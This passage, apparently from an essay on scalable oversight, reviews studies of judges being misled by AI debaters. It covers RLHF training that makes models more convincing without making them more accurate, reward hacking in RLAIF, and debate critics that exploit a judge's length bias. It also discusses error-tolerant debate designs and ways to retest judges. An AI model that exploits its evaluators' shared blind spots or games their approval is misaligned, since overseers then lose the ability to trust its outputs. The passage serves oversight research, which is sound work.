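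More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the altered side. The odds of choosing it rose by 19% with each step in confidence, so they would nearly triple from the bottom of the scale to the top. The evidence is weak (p = 0.048) and comes from one of several exploratory comparisons. If the effect holds up, weighting verdicts by confidence would give extra weight to those that manipulation had influenced.

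Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. However, they used only four stories and never varied the order within a story, so the culprits in two of the stories may simply have been easier to identify.

### Training on approval

Liu and colleagues told their model which techniques to use, but an earlier experiment showed that training on human approval can make a model more misleading without anyone asking for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer reading-comprehension questions and write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong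 answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading task and 18 points more often on the programming task.

Some of the trained models' programs were faulty but passed every test that the human evaluators wrote for them. A judge who ran a few tests before saying "99%" would have felt justified. The models were small by today's standards and the judges had little time, so the figures are dated. But the experiment shows that training can reduce judges' discrimination as well as their calibration. When people accept more of the wrong answers, lowering all their probabilities doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

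*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this during training. Reward hacking means that a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human raters. The team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and was not trained.

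In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

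Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge's verdicts became less informative about which solutions were correct. Adding a critic kept the verdicts informative for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to that model. The solver learned more slowly with a critic because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver, which may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

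The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every case, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle flaw. They think trained debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

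A better judge may be harder to exploit in this way but is probably not immune. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler, their measure of length bias was 0.55 for a small model and about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

These results are encouraging for debate, but they are weak evidence about people who are nearly certain. Kenton and colleagues measured how well an AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched the truth, and didn't ask for probabilities. The experiment also used mathematics problems, which have definite answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that even coding has aims that are harder to check, such as producing code that other people can maintain. On such tasks, nobody could have plotted accuracy and seen it fall while approval rose.

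### Debates designed to tolerate human error

Some researchers hope to design the procedure so that a limited number of human errors can't decide the outcome. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, proposes one such design. Alice, an AI debater, tries to establish a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. The debate ends with questions that people answer. Bob may overrule a small fraction ε of their answers, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds after those changes.

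The reasoning is that if people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob can use his allowance to correct those answers, and a false claim that depended on them would then fail. Nobody needs to know in advance which answers are wrong or how sure people were of them. A confident error does no more harm than a hesitant one, as long as the fraction of wrong answers stays within ε.

Bob could cheat by deciding what to overrule after seeing which answers help Alice. To prevent this, Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy, separately for each question, whether to overrule the human answer. A random sample of questions shows whether the copy overrules too many. However, the copy must work out a good strategy before the debate begins. Irving's post presents a design and some theory but no experiment, and the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing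 power.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. Irving suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on some questions and comparing their answers with the original ones. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by what still allows useful progress.

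Wei Dai also raised a problem that Irving's reply did not address. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops. Answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of those about all possible programs, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice could then win only by proving the result without human help. Wei Dai wasn't sure how far this analogy applies to ordinary questions. If it does apply, the procedure would reject many true claims in order to protect judges from false ones.

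Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected to describing human error with a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and those mistakes are fairly random, but manipulation produces mistakes in a chosen direction. It therefore matters which questions ε refers to. Irving notes that developers can watch trained debaters to see which questions they put to people. Developers would still have to measure how often people answer those questions wrongly, and remeasure whenever the debaters change.

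Juries are another possible safeguard. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call exploiting a judge's systematic errors "judge hacking". According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. It also predicts that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve the majority's error however large the jury is, as Carro and colleagues saw in their panels of identical AI judges.

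Carro and colleagues don't regard their results as a full test of this idea. They assigned the statements their debaters argued for, so the experiment measures how juries do on average. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a jury must also withstand the worst claims a hostile debater could steer towards, and nobody has yet shown that a human jury can do this.

### Sound evidence that adds up to the wrong answer

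Irving also co-authored *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which is much less optimistic. It considers a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which gives an estimated probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that this estimate could be far too high even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

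One reason is that selection favors errors that reviewers miss. The paper adds that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. An AI system doing research might give a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested. Human reviewers may also face far more research than they can read carefully, and some of it may rest on arguments they can't follow.

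The other reason applies even when every piece of research is sound. Studies that rely on the same theory can all fail together if the theory is wrong, just as one flawed argument can mislead a whole panel of judges. If ten studies each double the odds that a new system is safe, an assessor who treats them as independent goes from even odds to 99.9%. But the ten studies may all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and be worthless if it is wrong. If the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, the probability that the system is safe is only about 90%.

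Correcting the judges of the individual studies wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it arises when somebody combines the results. It could happen even if each judge were perfectly calibrated about the study they read. The paper argues that existing forms of debate don't solve this problem either. They break a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

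This is a serious problem for procedures that tolerate a small share of errors, because if one mistaken assumption supports most of the evidence, the number of wrong answers understates how much depends on that assumption. However, the paper is an argument about future research programmes and does not measure how overconfident real assessments are. It also accepts that breaking up a hard question is useful whenever people can judge the parts better than the whole.

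Ordinary science has the same weaknesses but usually recovers, because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. The paper's main concern is that an organisation may be unable to recover after deploying a dangerous system. For the same reason, waiting to see how approvals turn out is a poor way to collect feedback for judges.

### Feedback and training

Performance feedback teaches judges how often they have been right when they felt certain. It remains useful only as long as that rate stays the same. Judges who learned from a record with 10% deceptive cases might sensibly say 85% when they feel sure, but they would still be far too confident if the share of deceptive cases rose to half. They would probably remain reluctant to say 99%, which would limit the harm from overconfidence but would not help them find the false claims.

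Frequent feedback would help if the answers arrived faster than the arguments changed, because judges could then review their record on last month's AI arguments instead of last year's. The organisation would still need a reliable way to find out which arguments were wrong, and the mistakes that survive training may be the ones its reviewers also miss. A new test should therefore use claims whose answers can be established without ordinary review.

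Teaching judges to recognise tricks assumes that future arguments will use the tricks they were taught. Liu and colleagues' results also show that recognising manipulation is hard. Only 30% of the judges of altered debates correctly identified the altered side. People reported noticing biased arguments in 55% of the altered debates, but also in 49% of the unaltered ones.

Those who identified the altered side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were about as accurate (52% against 51%). The altered side was right about half the time, so distrusting it was unlikely to help much. Spotting tricks would be more useful if dishonest advocates used them more often than honest ones. But if tricks win approval, training will teach advocates on both sides to use them, and a judge who distrusts every polished argument will reject many true claims.

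Teaching judges to look for evidence that would be hard to produce for a false claim may work better. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Those who relied on it may have been better judges anyway, or may have read debates where the physical evidence happened to point to the culprit. Researchers could settle this by telling a random half of the judges to check such evidence first. Some of the arguments should come from a current model that has practised against judges with the same training, because the benefit might disappear once the model adapts.

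### Payment and recalibration

Proper scoring rules reward honest reports regardless of the arguments, but they don't help when a deceptive argument has changed the belief being reported.

The organisation can also miss a sharp decline in judges' real work if it scores them only on ordinary test claims, because their scores and pay will stay the same. Under the logarithmic score, a judge who always says 98% would lose about 0.37 nats per verdict at the 1977 error rate for ordinary questions. If half the cases were deceptive, the same judge would lose 1.63 nats, more than twice the 0.69 they would lose by always saying 50%. The organisation should add claims with current AI arguments to the scored test and compare judges only with others who saw the same arguments. Otherwise it would punish whoever happened to get the most deceptive ones.

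Recalibration applies an old record to a new verdict, so it depends most directly on the future resembling the past. If the organisation knew the share of deceptive arguments, it could recalculate the correction, but usually it can only work out how large a share it could tolerate. At the 1977 rates, the deceptive share would have to be below about 17% to keep errors below 20% of the confident verdicts. Errors could not be kept below 5% even if no questions were deceptive.

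New data could also change the shape of the correction. If accuracy doesn't rise with confidence, as in Liu and colleagues' debates, the best slope is close to zero, and the correction replaces every verdict with roughly the share of claims that are true. If deceptive arguments produce the most confidence, the slope could be negative at the top of the scale. An organisation that found this should stop treating confidence as evidence until it understands why its judges are failing. It shouldn't simply reverse their verdicts, because the pattern might not hold for the next set of arguments.

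Capping judges' probabilities is safer here than adjusting them with a curve. A cap of 90% is still much too high if only 59% of the verdicts are right, but it prevents any single judge from approving a claim that requires 99% confidence. This protection comes from the decision rule, so it doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the error rate.

### Pooling

Pooling works best when judges make different mistakes, but training against a panel tends to leave arguments that exploit the mistakes the judges share. Suppose a system has two kinds of misleading argument, in equal numbers. The first kind fools each judge 30% of the time, independently of the other judges. The second kind exploits a common misconception, so 30% of these arguments fool every judge and the rest fool none.

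With a single judge, both kinds of argument succeed equally often, so training doesn't favor either. If three judges must all agree, arguments that fool judges independently succeed only 2.7% of the time, while arguments that exploit the misconception still succeed 30% of the time. Of the misleading arguments that get through, 92% now exploit the misconception. If the system learns from these successes, almost all its misleading arguments will soon do so, and adding more judges with the same misconception won't help.

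The panel is still an improvement at first, because it accepts about 16% of the misleading arguments instead of 30%. But unanimous agreement would be weaker evidence after training, so an organisation that relied on the judges' correlation from before training would extremize too much. This is a reason to keep $k$ at 1 or below when the system has trained on verdicts from the same panel or from similar people. It is also the best argument for diverse juries, as long as the jurors differ in the misconceptions that matter.

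### Testing again after training

An organisation should repeat its tests after every training run that uses its judges' verdicts, because such training selects for arguments that persuade the judges. Large changes can be detected with few verdicts. If the error rate among confident verdicts rises from 9% to 41%, checking about a dozen new confident verdicts will reveal the rise in four cases out of five. Detecting a rise from 9% to 15% equally reliably would take about 140.

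*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests two sources of claims for tests of this kind. One is questions that experts can answer easily but the judges can't. The other is research with results that are available to the testers but came too late for the model's training data. The paper also proposes an exercise in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The errors the second team misses would show what reviewers overlook and how serious those errors are.

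It would also help to keep some judges whose verdicts are never used in training, and to have them read the same new arguments as the regular judges. If only the regular judges start making confident errors more often, the system has probably learned their weaknesses, and replacing or mixing the judges may help. If both groups get worse, the system has probably found weaknesses that most people share, and the organisation needs a different procedure or another source of evidence. Nobody has tried this comparison with human judges of AI debates.

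Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests a simpler warning sign. If judges approve a growing share of a system's arguments while its accuracy on claims with known answers stays the same or falls, the system is learning to persuade them. An organisation can plot both figures throughout training. The comparison is only as good as the claims used to measure accuracy, and it can miss a system that has become more misleading on questions nobody can check.
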